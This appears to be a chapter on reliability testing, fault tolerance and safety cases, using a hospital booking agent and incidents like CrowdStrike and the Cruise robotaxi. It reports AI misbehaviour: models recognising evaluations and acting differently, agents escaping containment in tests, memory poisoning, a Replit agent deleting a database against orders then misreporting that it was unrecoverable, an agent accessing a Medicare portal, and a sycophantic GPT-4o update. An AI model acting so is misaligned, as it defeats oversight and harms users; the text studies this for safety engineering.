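Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

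p ≈ 3/n

If a system's failure rate were higher than 3/n, it would have less than a 5% chance of passing all n tests. Statisticians therefore call 3/n the upper limit at 95% confidence. The true rate may be much lower, but the tests don't show that it is.

An AI agent that passes 300 tests could still fail 1% of the time. At that rate, a million tasks a day would result in 10,000 failures.

| Tests passed without a failure | Failure rate the tests cannot rule out | Failures a day at a million tasks a day |
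|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

The same reasoning applies to hours of operation. Aviation's best-known target is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. To support it at 95% confidence, a test would have to run without a failure for about 3 billion hours, or roughly 340,000 years.

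The target is not too strict. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems. But they add that the target, as usually quoted, excludes software faults.

### Why more testing does not close the gap

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, looked for ways to shorten the wait for a failure, such as testing many copies at once. If a system is allowed to fail in only one of a billion ten-hour flights, a tester with one copy would wait about 1.14 million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, the wait would still be 114 years, and few projects can afford to test more than ten copies of an expensive flight computer.

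Another way to estimate a failure rate is to repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six experimental programs. Even assuming that the trend would continue far beyond the data, they found that exposing the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Combining several versions of a program doesn't avoid the problem either, because the engineer has to know how often they fail together. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, two will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. Butler and Finelli imagine that the true figure is once in 10 million hours. A test lasting a hundred years would probably show no joint failures, and the engineer might conclude that the versions were independent even though they fail together about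 a thousand times as often as independent versions would.

Littlewood and Strigini reach much the same conclusion by asking what a reasonable person should believe after a clean run. If someone starts with no relevant knowledge and sees a program run for t₀ hours without failing, their probability that it will survive another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Running for 1,000 hours without a failure justifies only even odds that the next 1,000 hours will also be free of failures. Someone who can test for only 1,000 hours but wants even odds on a million must already be nearly that confident before the test starts.

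Neither paper claims that very reliable software is impossible. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly had no more than three minutes of downtime a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990. But it is hard to know in advance that a particular program will do as well. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they also deny having set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, on how reliable anyone can show software to be. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence it is practical to collect.

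This is fairly good news for the hospital, whose targets are modest. To show that the agent misreads fewer than one urgent letter in 10,000, the hospital would need it to read 30,000 test letters without a mistake. A computer could probably run that test over a weekend, but someone has to determine the right answer for each letter, which would take a nurse 500 hours at one letter a minute. Littlewood and Strigini anticipated this problem in 2011, writing that faster computers had made very long tests feasible, so doubts about the test equipment and the means of judging the answers had become more important.

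### Other grounds for confidence

Engineers rarely rely on testing alone. They trust a new bridge partly because the same firm has built similar bridges that stayed up. Littlewood and Strigini estimate how far this helps with software. If a development method has succeeded on all n previous projects, and we know nothing else about it, the probability that it succeeds next time is

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

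After ten successes, the estimated chance that the next product meets its target is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that it misses. Even this estimate assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of similarity between programs. The Therac-25 radiation therapy machine seemed similar enough to its predecessors, but it gave several patients massive overdoses.

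Certification has nevertheless relied heavily on good practice. The aviation guidance that Littlewood and Strigini quote tells developers how to work but sets no numerical requirement for software errors, because no available method could give a trustworthy estimate. The general industrial safety standard, IEC 61508, recommends statistical testing, most strongly for the most critical systems, but *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that another part of the standard says very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini were still complaining that there was little hard evidence of how much the recommended practices helped.

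A formal proof can cover every input at once, including the one that would turn up in 5,000 years. It still applies only to a written description of the program and its surroundings, which may be wrong, and the proof itself may contain a mistake. Littlewood and Strigini suggest treating a proof as evidence for a "probability of perfection", the chance that the program has no faults at all. If an engineer has good reason to be 99% sure that a small program is perfect, the chance that a software fault ever makes it fail is at most 1%, even over the lifetime of a whole fleet. That is lower than the 10% implied by the billion-hour target. But nobody has collected figures on how often "proved" properties turn out to be false, so it is hard to say when 99% is justified.

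A proof might show that the hospital's booking code never moves an urgent patient past the deadline without a clerk's agreement. It can't show that the model reads letters correctly, because nobody can write a complete logical definition of a correct reading.

The most practical response is to rely less on the software. Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* recommends designs whose reliability doesn't depend directly on quantities that nobody can measure. British nuclear guidelines from the early 1990s told analysts never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed better protection had to get it from a separate system, preferably one simple enough to check thoroughly. Two systems that each fail once in 10,000 demands would fail together once in 100 million if their failures were independent, but the hospital's fault tree was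 misleading because it assumed independence. A mechanical interlock at least doesn't share the software's bugs, and on the Therac-20 that was enough to protect patients.

### When tests do not resemble use

All the calculations above assume that the tests are a fair sample of the real work. Littlewood and Strigini say that engineers can't use tests from one environment to calculate software's reliability in another. If the hospital tests the agent on 300 tidy letters from one practice, it learns little about how the agent will handle letters that a doctor dictates in the car. The assumption is harder to satisfy with AI, partly because people use general-purpose models for varied work and change what they ask as they learn what the models can do.

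The system under test also changes. Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim needs results from the exact configuration in use, and that a new model, prompt or tool can invalidate earlier results. The hospital's agent handles at most 400 letters a day. If the developer replaces the model every 90 days, each version handles no more than 36,000 letters. Even if staff checked every letter and found no mistakes, they could not rule out a failure rate of 1 in 12,000, and they would have to start counting again with the next version.

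Attackers choose their inputs, so a random sample is poor evidence of how often they will succeed. They can also make failures depend on one another. Pan and colleagues cite demonstrations in which someone influences an agent's later actions by planting false material in its memory or in the documents it searches. One hostile letter could affect the next hundred bookings, so the hospital could not treat them as independent trials.

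A test can also run without the product's full safeguards. Pan and colleagues mention cyber evaluations in which AI agents got past their containment and affected real systems while the usual safeguards were reduced or off. Such a test can show what an agent can do, but its failure rate doesn't apply to the version with safeguards on.

The most awkward problem, which David Robinson warned about, is that a model may recognise when it is being tested. An appointment agent could recognise a test because every patient is called Jane Doe, the database is nearly empty, or someone has left a tempting mistake in plain view. Developers have seen models write, in their reasoning before an answer, that a task looks like an evaluation.

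Suppose the agent recognises every test and follows the booking rules during it, but breaks them on 2% of real tasks. It will pass every test, whether there are 300 or 3 million. As tests are added, the calculated limit on its failure rate will shrink towards zero while the real rate stays at 2%. This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone, since it may have learnt in training to take extra care with tasks that look a certain way. A model that remarks on being tested may not behave differently as a result, so the tester has to check whether it does.

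More realistic tests should help, but a tester can't be sure of having removed every clue that the agent is being tested. The hospital could instead have a nurse check a random sample of real bookings each week. Because the bookings are real, the agent has no test to recognise. But the hospital has to put the agent into use to get this evidence, and some patients may be harmed before the nurse finds a problem.

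### Putting numbers on AI risk anyway

Some people try to estimate AI risks without a reliable failure record. They can start with probabilistic risk assessment, a method from nuclear power. The analyst lists events that could start an accident, follows each one through the safeguards that might stop it, and combines the probability of each path with the harm it leads to. For a pump or valve, the probabilities can come from maintenance records. For the hospital's agent, the analyst would have to take some probabilities from tests, which have the weaknesses just described, and guess others. Littlewood and Strigini require the analyst at least to vary the uncertain software figures, including to their worst plausible values, and see whether the conclusion changes.

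Cyber misuse is harder to estimate because it depends on what attackers decide to do. A modeller can divide an attack into steps, such as finding a weak computer, breaking into it and stealing data. Experts then estimate how many groups will attempt the attack, how likely each step is to succeed with and without an AI model's help, and how much damage would follow. These estimates are mostly opinions, though test results may inform them.

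Small disagreements between experts about each step of an attack can produce large disagreements about the whole. If an attack has five steps and each succeeds half the time without AI, the whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time. An expert who thinks AI raises the success rate of each step to 60% would put the whole attack at about 8%, while one who thinks 70% would put it at about 17%. The ten-point difference on each step roughly doubles the overall estimate that a policymaker would see.

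A proposal from July 2026 tries to connect the path of a failure to a number. Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, first describe how a failure spreads through a system. In a warehouse robot, for example, a corrupted sensor reading leads to bad data, a slow decision, a missed deadline and an unsafe movement. They then calculate the risk that remains after controls as

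(F × R × E × S × A) / K

F is how often the threat arises, R is how easily it can reach the system, and E is how easily an attacker can exploit it. S is the severity of the final outcome, and A is how much the failure grows as it spreads. K is the benefit of the controls, calculated as the probability of catastrophe under a baseline policy divided by the probability with the controls in place.

For the robot, K is about 1.5. During the three-quarters of a second after the fault enters, the controls reduce the probability of catastrophe from about 77% to 51%. The remaining risk is 2,563,283, compared with 966,412 for an AI agent that processes bank loans. Karim and colleagues also ran 5,000 simulations of the robot with varied inputs and got an average of 2,553,038. Close agreement is expected because the simulations used the same model. It suggests that the arithmetic is right, but the simulations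 did not test the model against real robots.

Karim and colleagues say the scores do not represent money or physical damage and are useful only for comparison. They leave it to future work to replace the expert-assigned inputs with measurements. Seven digits is far too much precision for such a score, particularly when one in twenty of the robot's simulated scores was above 6.7 million.

Checking any of these estimates requires counting both the failures and the occasions on which a failure could have happened. Pan and colleagues point out that records of AI failures rarely include the number of occasions. Without that number, ten reported accidents could mean an alarming failure rate, if the system had done a hundred tasks, or an impressively low one, if it had done a billion. For cyberattacks, even the number of failures is uncertain, because some victims never find out they were attacked.

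### Whether rough numbers help

Littlewood and Strigini did much to show the limits of probabilities, but they still defend using them. They argue that people who disagree about which safety practices work best are disagreeing about how likely accidents are, and that it's better to do so explicitly. If the calculation shows that nobody has good grounds for confidence in a flight control system, they consider that a benefit of the method. They also think it unreasonable to exempt software from numerical requirements when engineers apply them to everything else.

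Some respected practitioners are reportedly "dead set against" calculating probabilities for design faults. They think it can't be done, and that demanding such numbers wastes money and tempts people to deceive themselves. The Therac-25 case supports their view. The figure of "one in 100 billion" in the machine's safety analysis sounds carefully measured, and it may well have discouraged people from looking further. Writing "we don't know" would have been more useful.

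Both sides have a point, and whether a rough estimate is good enough depends largely on how it is used. Suppose the hospital estimates that a second nurse would prevent between 20 and 80 late diagnoses a year, and a better calendar link between 1 and 5. These are rough guesses, but even the lowest estimate for the nurse is higher than the highest for the link, so the hospital can choose the nurse if the costs are similar. If the estimate for the link were 10 to 60, the hospital couldn't tell which was better, but it would at least know that it needed better evidence. Rough numbers are much more dangerous when a company uses a very small one to argue that a system needs no further protection.

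*Safety analysis of the Therac-25* describes a study AECL made after the accidents, which gave every software event the same failure rate of one in 10,000 per hour. This is hard to defend, because some software failures are more likely than others, and AECL admitted in its report that the results depended on the figure chosen. But the fault trees still showed which combinations of failures could hurt a patient. A consultant who inspected the code could not become confident in the parts that spread the beam and selected its energy. AECL fitted interlocks that worked without the computer instead of trying to settle the matter with a better estimate.

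## What the system does after it has failed

The interlocks AECL fitted could protect patients because a radiotherapy machine is in a safe state when its beam is off. The patient can get down from the table and come back another day. An airliner over the Atlantic has no safe state within reach, so its designers need a plan other than shutting it down.

There are five common designs, and most real systems combine several of them.

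| Design | In engineering | In software | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in a safe state | A train's air brakes come on when a hose between carriages breaks | Windows halts the machine when its core meets an error it can't handle | Stopping does no harm |
| Continue at full service | A flight computer outvotes a broken processor and carries on | A video service moves viewers to another server when one dies | The spare hasn't failed for the same reason |
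| Degrade gracefully | A car with a faulty engine sensor limits its power, so that the driver can still reach a garage | A shop's website shows its bestsellers when the program that makes personal suggestions is down | Someone has decided which functions matter most |
| Contain the damage | A ship's bulkheads keep the water in one compartment | A hosting company runs each customer's website in a separate virtual machine | The boundary holds |
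| Restore an earlier state | A pilot breaks off a bad landing and climbs back to try again | A database cancels a half-finished transaction | The earlier state was good and nothing irreversible has happened since |

Physical systems can rarely return completely to an earlier state. For example, a pilot who climbs back to a safe height has burnt fuel getting there. Software, however, can often restore its data exactly.

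### Recovery blocks

Brian Randell's group at Newcastle University built a method on this advantage in 1975. The purpose, according to Randell (1978), in *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance*, a reprint of the original paper, was to cope with design mistakes left in the software as well as the occasional hardware malfunction. A study for NASA, Melliar-Smith (1983), in *Development of Software Fault-Tolerance Techniques*, sets out how a recovery block works:

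1. The computer runs the preferred version of a piece of program, and saves the old value of each outside variable just before the program changes it.
2. An acceptance test checks the result.
3. If the result passes, the program moves on.
4. If the result fails, or the version crashes or takes too long, the computer restores the old values and runs the next version.
5. If every version fails, the larger block around this one restores its own earlier state and tries its own alternative.

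The later versions may do less than the first, which allows graceful degradation within a few lines of code. In one of Melliar-Smith's examples, a program has to add an item to a list. The first two versions add it by different methods. The third keeps the list but drops the item, the fourth keeps the item but loses the list, and the fifth leaves an empty list. The last three each give a warning.

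The acceptance test doesn't have to prove that the answer is correct. For a program that sorts numbers, Melliar-Smith's test checks only that the output is in order and has the same sum as the input. A faulty program that turned 6, 1, 5 into 2, 4, 6 would pass, since both lists add up to 12.

How much a recovery block helps depends mostly on this test. In the simplest case of Melliar-Smith's analysis, a version goes wrong with probability r because of a mistake of its own, and with probability s because of a mistake that all the versions and the test share. The test misses a fraction g of the first kind and all of the second. Without a recovery block, the chance of a wrong result is about r + s. With one, the chance of an undetected wrong result is about

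g × r + s

Suppose the test misses a tenth of the errors it could catch. In a new program where 1% of results have errors the test could catch and 0.1% have errors it can't, the recovery block cuts wrong results from 1.1% to 0.2%. In a thoroughly tested program where those rates are 0.01% and 0.05%, it cuts wrong results only from 0.06% to 0.051%. Melliar-Smith expected flight-control software to resemble the second program, because testing removes random mistakes but leaves the ones the testers also made. Adding a third or fourth version hardly changes these figures.

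Once a program has accepted a block's result, it can recover only by undoing the larger block around it. With several programs, one program's recovery can force others to undo their work too, which Randell and Xu (2025), in *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations*, call the "domino effect". Suppose the hospital's agent cancels an appointment at 9:20 and the patient-transport program cancels the taxi a minute later. If the agent goes back to 9:15, the transport program has to go back as well. The transport program's last saved state may be from 8:50, which could force the agent back further. A single error can leave all the programs unable to recover unless their designers coordinate the points to which they return.

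### Crashing on purpose

Programs crash however carefully people write them, so every program has to be able to recover from a crash. In *Crash-Only Software*, George Candea and Armando Fox (2003) argue that a program therefore needs no other way of stopping. In their design, the only way to stop a program is to crash it, and the only way to start it is to run its recovery procedure. In their informal comparison, an orderly restart of Windows XP took 61 seconds, while a restart after a crash took 48 seconds and lost no important data.

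In crash-only software, the recovery code runs every time the program starts, so engineers find its faults before an emergency. The off switch is outside the program and uses none of its code, so a faulty program can't block it. The program keeps any data worth saving in a separate store. Every request has a time limit, and if a component doesn't answer in time, a recovery program may restart it without waiting to confirm that it has failed.

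The waiting program then sends its request again. This is safe if the request is *idempotent*, which means that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. "Cancel appointment 5512" is idempotent, but repeating "Book the next free slot" can book a second slot, which is how the hospital's worksheet came to include a patient with two slots. Giving each request a number would fix this, because the database could then ignore repeats. If a request can't be made safe to repeat, Candea and Fox suggest undoing it, compensating for it, or tolerating the inconsistency.

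Netflix went further and deliberately causes failures in its live service. Around 2010 its engineers wrote Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down the company's own servers at random during office hours, when engineers are at their desks to deal with anything that breaks. The hospital could run a similar test by switching the agent off for an hour on a quiet day, with a supervisor watching, to see whether the clerks can book patients without it.

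Restarting can also destroy evidence. *Exploring the Role of Diagnosis in Software Failure* (Hatton, 2001) points out that most personal computer crashes leave no trace after a restart, and that an undiagnosed fault will cause another failure. Hatton thinks investigators made this mistake with the 1994 Chinook helicopter crash in Scotland, when they found no evidence that the engine-control software had failed and blamed the pilots. A recovery program should therefore save a record of what went wrong before it restarts anything.

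### The CrowdStrike update

Restarting works well against faults that depend on timing or a passing overload, but it doesn't help when the computer reads a bad file each time it starts. CrowdStrike's security software, Falcon, runs in the core of Windows, so it can crash the whole machine. The company regularly sends Falcon small files that describe new kinds of attack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent a faulty one.

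CrowdStrike's root cause analysis of August 2024 explains that the new file contained a rule with 21 inputs, while the code on customers' machines supplied only 20. Earlier rules had accepted anything in the 21st place, so Falcon had never tried to read it. The new rule made Falcon read past the end of the list, and Windows halted. The acceptance test that checked such files before release missed the error because it was built on the same mistaken assumption that the code would supply 21 inputs. CrowdStrike then sent the file to all its customers at once instead of trying it on a small group first.

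CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty Falcon file after 78 minutes. This protected machines that hadn't yet received it but did little for the others, which Microsoft estimated at about 8.5 million. Falcon loads early when Windows starts, to catch attacks that begin then, so an affected machine tended to crash again before it could download the corrected file. A few managed to download it after repeated restarts. For most, someone had to start the machine in recovery mode and delete the faulty file, and if the disk was encrypted, they first had to find its recovery key. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights. In England, the outage took down the appointment and records system at most family doctors' practices.

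Halting is a reasonable response on any one of those machines, because Windows could corrupt data by continuing after such an error. But the design assumes that someone can then restart the machine, and CrowdStrike's repair could reach a machine only after it had started. The company has since added a check on the number of inputs and begun releasing these files in stages, which should make a repeat less likely and limit its spread. Neither change would get a crashed machine running again. A small piece of code that counted failed starts and restored the previous file after the second one would probably have let the machines start normally.

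### Enough time to act

Each of these designs works only if it works quickly enough. In the simplest terms:

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time until harm

Karim and colleagues modelled a warehouse robot that moves from "compromised" through "detected" and "contained" to "recovered", unless it reaches "catastrophic" first. The whole window for responding is three-quarters of a second, which is too short for a person to do anything useful, so the robot needs an automatic device that stops it.

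The hospital has longer to respond, though perhaps less time than its staff expect. Suppose an update makes the agent misread the clinic calendars and wrongly cancel 40 appointments a minute. A clerk checks its activity every 30 minutes. If the fault starts just after a check, the agent cancels 1,200 appointments before anyone notices. If the clerk then needs ten minutes to find out who may switch it off, it cancels another 400.

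| Measure | Situation when the clerk looks | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,200 wrong cancellations, and the patients have been getting messages | Everything |
| A limit of 2 cancellations a minute | 60 wrong cancellations, and the patients have been getting messages | Cancelling a real clinic of 40 takes 20 minutes |
| Messages wait for an hour | 1,200 wrong cancellations, and no patient has heard | Other patients may take the empty slots |
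| A log that can undo each change | 1,200 wrong cancellations that a program can reverse | The log can't recall messages |

The rate limit slows the damage but doesn't help anyone notice it. If the hospital adds an alarm that rings when the agent has been at its limit for five minutes, the clerk finds 10 wrong cancellations instead of 60. The alarm will also ring when the agent is working properly but has to cancel a whole clinic because a consultant is ill, though it is useful for someone to check then too.

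Delaying messages by an hour allows time to stop the agent before the first one is sent. Detection takes up to 30 minutes, the decision 10 and switching off perhaps 5, for a total of 45 minutes. If the clerk checked only once an hour, the total would be 75 minutes, and 600 patients would have received a message before the agent stopped. A patient with an appointment this afternoon can't wait an hour for news, so a clerk should handle same-day changes.

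The undo log shortens the repair by recording what each appointment was before the agent changed it, in a place where the agent can't alter the record. A clerk would need 60 hours to restore 1,200 appointments by hand at three minutes each, while a program could use the log to restore them in minutes. The program can only put patients back into slots that are still empty, so the hospital should keep cancelled slots out of use for the same hour that it holds the messages. With all of these measures, the hospital would have a few dozen wrong entries to reverse, and no patient would know about them.

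### The Cruise robotaxi

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi. The Nissan's driver fled. The robotaxi, which was empty and belonged to the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, hit the woman at 18.6 mph, ran over her with its left front wheel, and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again and dragged her 20 feet.

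The Cruise car was carrying out a safety measure. Developers often program self-driving cars to seek a "minimal risk condition" after something goes wrong, which usually means parking out of the way of traffic. Cruise's software responded according to the type of collision. The car was to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a person, but pull over in the outermost lane after a side collision, which Cruise ranked as less severe.

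In an analysis that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator, the engineering consultancy Exponent explained why the software chose wrongly. The software estimated where the car had struck the woman from tracking data recorded just before the impact. At that moment the laser sensors detected only her raised leg, bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her at the car's side. Even with that error, the car should have stayed in its lane, which was already the outermost one, but its map had the edge of the lane wrong. A camera on the left captured the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software didn't recognise them.

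Another safety mechanism ended the dragging, more or less by accident. Cruise had defined five degraded states for a car with something wrong with it:

- carry on until the end of the shift
- finish the current trip, then return for repair
- pull over at the side of the road
- slow down gradually while steering away from places such as junctions
- stop quickly in the lane

This graceful degradation scheme is careful, but it ranks faults by how well the car can still drive, so it doesn't cover a car that drives normally with a person underneath. As the woman's body held the car back, one rear wheel turned at a different speed from the others. The software treated this as a fault in the car 5.8 seconds after the impact, and the car stopped three seconds later. It might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet, according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024).

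Cruise also had remote assistance staff in Arizona who could have helped. They connected to the car within about five seconds, and one of them saw that it was already pulling over. The design allowed only a twentieth of a second for a decision that a person needed several seconds to make. Koopman thinks the car should have waited for the staff. He can imagine the designers were reacting to criticism of Cruise after earlier robotaxis stopped and blocked the streets. Those blockages were a real problem because a stationary car can hold up an ambulance, but a short wait adds little risk compared with moving a car when nobody knows where the injured person is.

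Exponent found no broken hardware and no software fault that could have contributed to the accident. Some staff said it was unrealistic to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such a collision. Koopman answers that other people will always cause accidents around robotaxis, and that developers' opinions about which scenarios are reasonable shouldn't replace a methodical analysis. Analysts would only have needed to ask what the pull-over manoeuvre does if the software is wrong about where the person is, without predicting the Nissan's involvement.

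Cruise was slow to detect the failure as well. It first classified the accident as a minor collision. A contractor at the scene saw a trail of blood, but his account didn't reach the managers in time to help. The full video was ready at 2:14 the next morning, but the system notified nobody until 6:28, when it had finished uploading the rest of the car's data. By then, an engineer had worked out from other data that the car had moved with the woman beneath it. Cruise had a written plan for such emergencies, but one employee said staff abandoned it because it took too much manual work.

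Meanwhile the other cars stayed on the road with the same collision software. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* gives 26 October as the date the company paused its driverless fleet, 24 days after the accident and two days after California suspended its permit. The November recall covered 950 vehicles, according to NHTSA, the American road safety regulator. Every car in the fleet would have responded the same way in the same situation, and on 3 October nobody at Cruise could have known how rare that situation was. The accident may have been an extremely rare event, as the chief executive had called it.

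### When stopping is not safe

The robotaxi was in the safest state available to it for a twentieth of a second, then left that state to try to reach a safer one. Whether a state is safe depends on the system's surroundings, and the system may be wrong about them. A car that stops in its lane is usually safe, but not if it stops on a level crossing.

Switching the agent off is the hospital's obvious safe state, but it is safe only while the clerks can keep up. The agent makes no more mistakes, but up to 400 letters a day keep arriving, and the clerks are used to seeing only a few of them. After two days there may be 800 unread letters, which would take 40 hours to book at three minutes each. Some of them are urgent, and an urgent patient who waits too long is the first hazard on the hospital's list, so leaving the agent off for too long causes the hazard that switching it off was meant to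 prevent. The hospital should find out how long the clerks can keep up before it has to switch the agent off.

The system would do better with some steps between full operation and shutdown. The agent could suggest bookings for a clerk to approve, or only sort the letters so that the clerks read the urgent ones first. If someone switches the agent off after it has moved 25 of a clinic's 40 patients, ordinary code should use the log to reverse those 25 moves. The agent should not be left to finish the job, because it may be what failed.

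Some actions can't be undone. If a hospital's system sends a patient's private medical details to a stranger, the hospital can apologise and tell the patient, but it can't make the stranger forget. The only defence is to catch the mistake before the message is sent, so irreversible steps should come last and have the strictest checks.

Every design in this section needs something to trigger it, which is a more serious difficulty for AI. The Ariane 5 unit raised an exception, and the CrowdStrike machines crashed to a blue screen. Candea and Fox's time limits catch a component that stops responding, but not one that promptly gives a wrong answer. Melliar-Smith warned that a design error could produce "plausible but subtly misleading results". He excluded from his analysis any "intelligent" system that could set its own goals, because nobody understood such systems well enough to consider their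 reliability.

Language models often make plausible mistakes like these, and the hospital's database will accept a booking that puts an urgent patient in the wrong month. Boston and colleagues require automatic processing to halt at their highest severity level, which they reserve for failures that compromise a whole process. The rule is sensible, but it can't stop a process over an error that no monitor has detected, such as the ones the researchers planted.

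The hospital can partly solve this with a recovery block, using the agent as the preferred version and a clerk as the alternative. The acceptance test is ordinary code that compares each booking with the priority box on the doctor's form, so it doesn't depend on how the agent read the letter. Melliar-Smith also reports a suggestion from NASA staff to keep an older, thoroughly checked version in reserve until the new one has been shown to be reliable. This suits a model that its developer keeps replacing, but it requires the developer to keep the old model available.

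### Undoing what an agent has done

Researchers have begun to build recovery into the software that surrounds agents. *GoEX*, a 2024 paper by Shishir Patil and colleagues at Berkeley, observes that people find it hard to check an agent's commands in advance and easier to judge the results. Its system therefore lets the agent act and lets the user undo the action. If an action can't be undone, the system limits the possible damage by restricting what the agent can access. *STRATUS*, a 2025 paper on agents that repair faults in cloud computing services, requires that a failed repair leave the service no worse than before. The agents can then undo a repair that doesn't work and try another.

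This is the old idea of the recovery block with a language model inside it, and it has the same limits. It suits cloud computing, where most changes are reversible and good measurements show whether a service is healthy. The hospital can easily undo changes to its database, but it can't undo what has happened to its patients. It also has no measurement that shows whether 400 letters were read correctly.

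The undo mechanism has to be independent of the agent too. In July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, an investor who was trying it out and had told it to change nothing. The agent then told him the data could not be restored, but he tried the restore function anyway and it worked. Recovery instructions should also be kept outside the agent, for much the same reason that Candea and Fox put the off switch outside the program.

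### Withdrawing a model

A developer that finds a fault in a released model can act for all its users at once. Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams set out the options in *Deployment Corrections*, a 2023 paper written when most such products were chatbots. A developer can block particular users, limit how often people can use the model, remove a feature, forbid a type of use, or shut the model down. They advised developers to keep control over access to their models, to prepare and rehearse these steps, and to warn business customers that the steps might be taken. A developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can no longer do most of this, because anyone may have a copy.

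OpenAI used one of these options in April 2025. On the 25th it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company's automated tests had looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, though some expert testers had felt it was slightly off. It took OpenAI a weekend to notice the problem, while hundreds of millions of people were using the product. On the 28th it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. The faulty answers were fluent and friendly, and no single one would have set off an alarm.

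Withdrawing a model also creates the hospital's problem on a larger scale. If the developer shuts down the model behind the appointment agent because of a fault that matters only to banks, the hospital loses its booking system at the same time. The hospital should ask the developer how much notice it would get, but plan for a shutdown without notice.

When an agent fails, more people need to know, including those whose systems it accessed. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. The company took at least a month to find out and at least another ten days to tell the government. In total, the government learned of the access between 72 and 101 days after it happened.

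OpenAI could restrict its agent as soon as it found out. But only the Australian authorities could close the portal, examine its records and decide whether to warn anyone. Unless they had noticed the access themselves, they couldn't start until they were told in September. The time condition therefore has to include the time it takes to tell whoever can limit the harm, and here that step alone took between 10 and 40 days.

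## Arguing that the analysis is good enough

The hospital now has a statement of use, a failure worksheet, a fault tree, a table of unsafe commands and a plan for switching the agent off. The chief executive, who didn't do the analysis, will probably have to decide whether this is enough to let the agent book real patients. A safety case should give her a claim about the agent, the evidence for it, the argument that connects the two, and the context in which the claim holds.

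### A small safety case

Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram. In Goal Structuring Notation, a widely used style, claims go in rectangles, the strategies that divide them into smaller claims go in parallelograms, and evidence goes in circles at the bottom. A small version for the hospital, written in words, might look like this.

| Part of the case | What the hospital writes |
|---|---|
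| Top claim | The appointment agent is acceptably safe |
| Context | The statement of use: adult outpatients, typed letters in English, at most 400 letters a day, a clerk on duty |
| Strategy | Argue over each hazard that the hospital has identified |
| First sub-claim | If an urgent patient is overdue, a member of staff finds out within one working day |
| Evidence for it | Six weeks of the morning lists of overdue patients, which a clerk compared with the original letters |
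| Second sub-claim | The appointments in the database match the ones that patients and clinic staff know about |
| Evidence for it | A comparison of 500 bookings with the messages patients received, and a rehearsal in which staff reversed a half-finished clinic move |

"Acceptably" needs a definition too. The hospital might say that the agent must leave no more urgent patients overdue than the clerks did last year. The evidence doesn't support a claim by itself. The chief executive can use the 500 matching bookings to judge next month's bookings only if somebody explains why those 500 are typical.

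Suppose the hospital had not identified its third hazard, sending private medical details to the wrong person. The diagram would look just as complete, and a reviewer could check every box against its evidence and find nothing wrong, even while the agent was sending messages about a patient's biopsy to her former address. The strategy covers only identified hazards, so the top claim also depends on an unstated claim that the hospital has found all the hazards that matter.

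The hospital should write that claim into the diagram. The evidence for it could be that two people did the analysis separately, the booking clerks read the list, and someone went through the past five years of complaints. This evidence shows how hard people looked for hazards, but it can't show that they found them all.

A long argument is also weaker than its separate steps suggest. If the top claim depends on ten smaller ones and the chief executive is 95% sure of each, she should be about 60% sure that all ten hold (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), assuming her doubts are independent. If they are related, the right figure could be anywhere from 50% to 95%.

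### The Nimrod

British regulators formally introduced safety cases for the nuclear industry in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. The regulator sets a goal and each operator argues that its own plant meets it, so plants can differ. After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, a public inquiry under Lord Cullen recommended safety cases for offshore platforms too. The armed forces had a safety case regime from 2002, according to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*.

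On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review* records that BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to figures from the official review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

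The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led that review, published in 2009, and called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". It missed the danger from a hot-air duct and from an in-flight refuelling modification. He concluded that if the safety case had been prepared with proper care, the fire risks would have been found and dealt with, and the aircraft would not have been lost. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces this passage.

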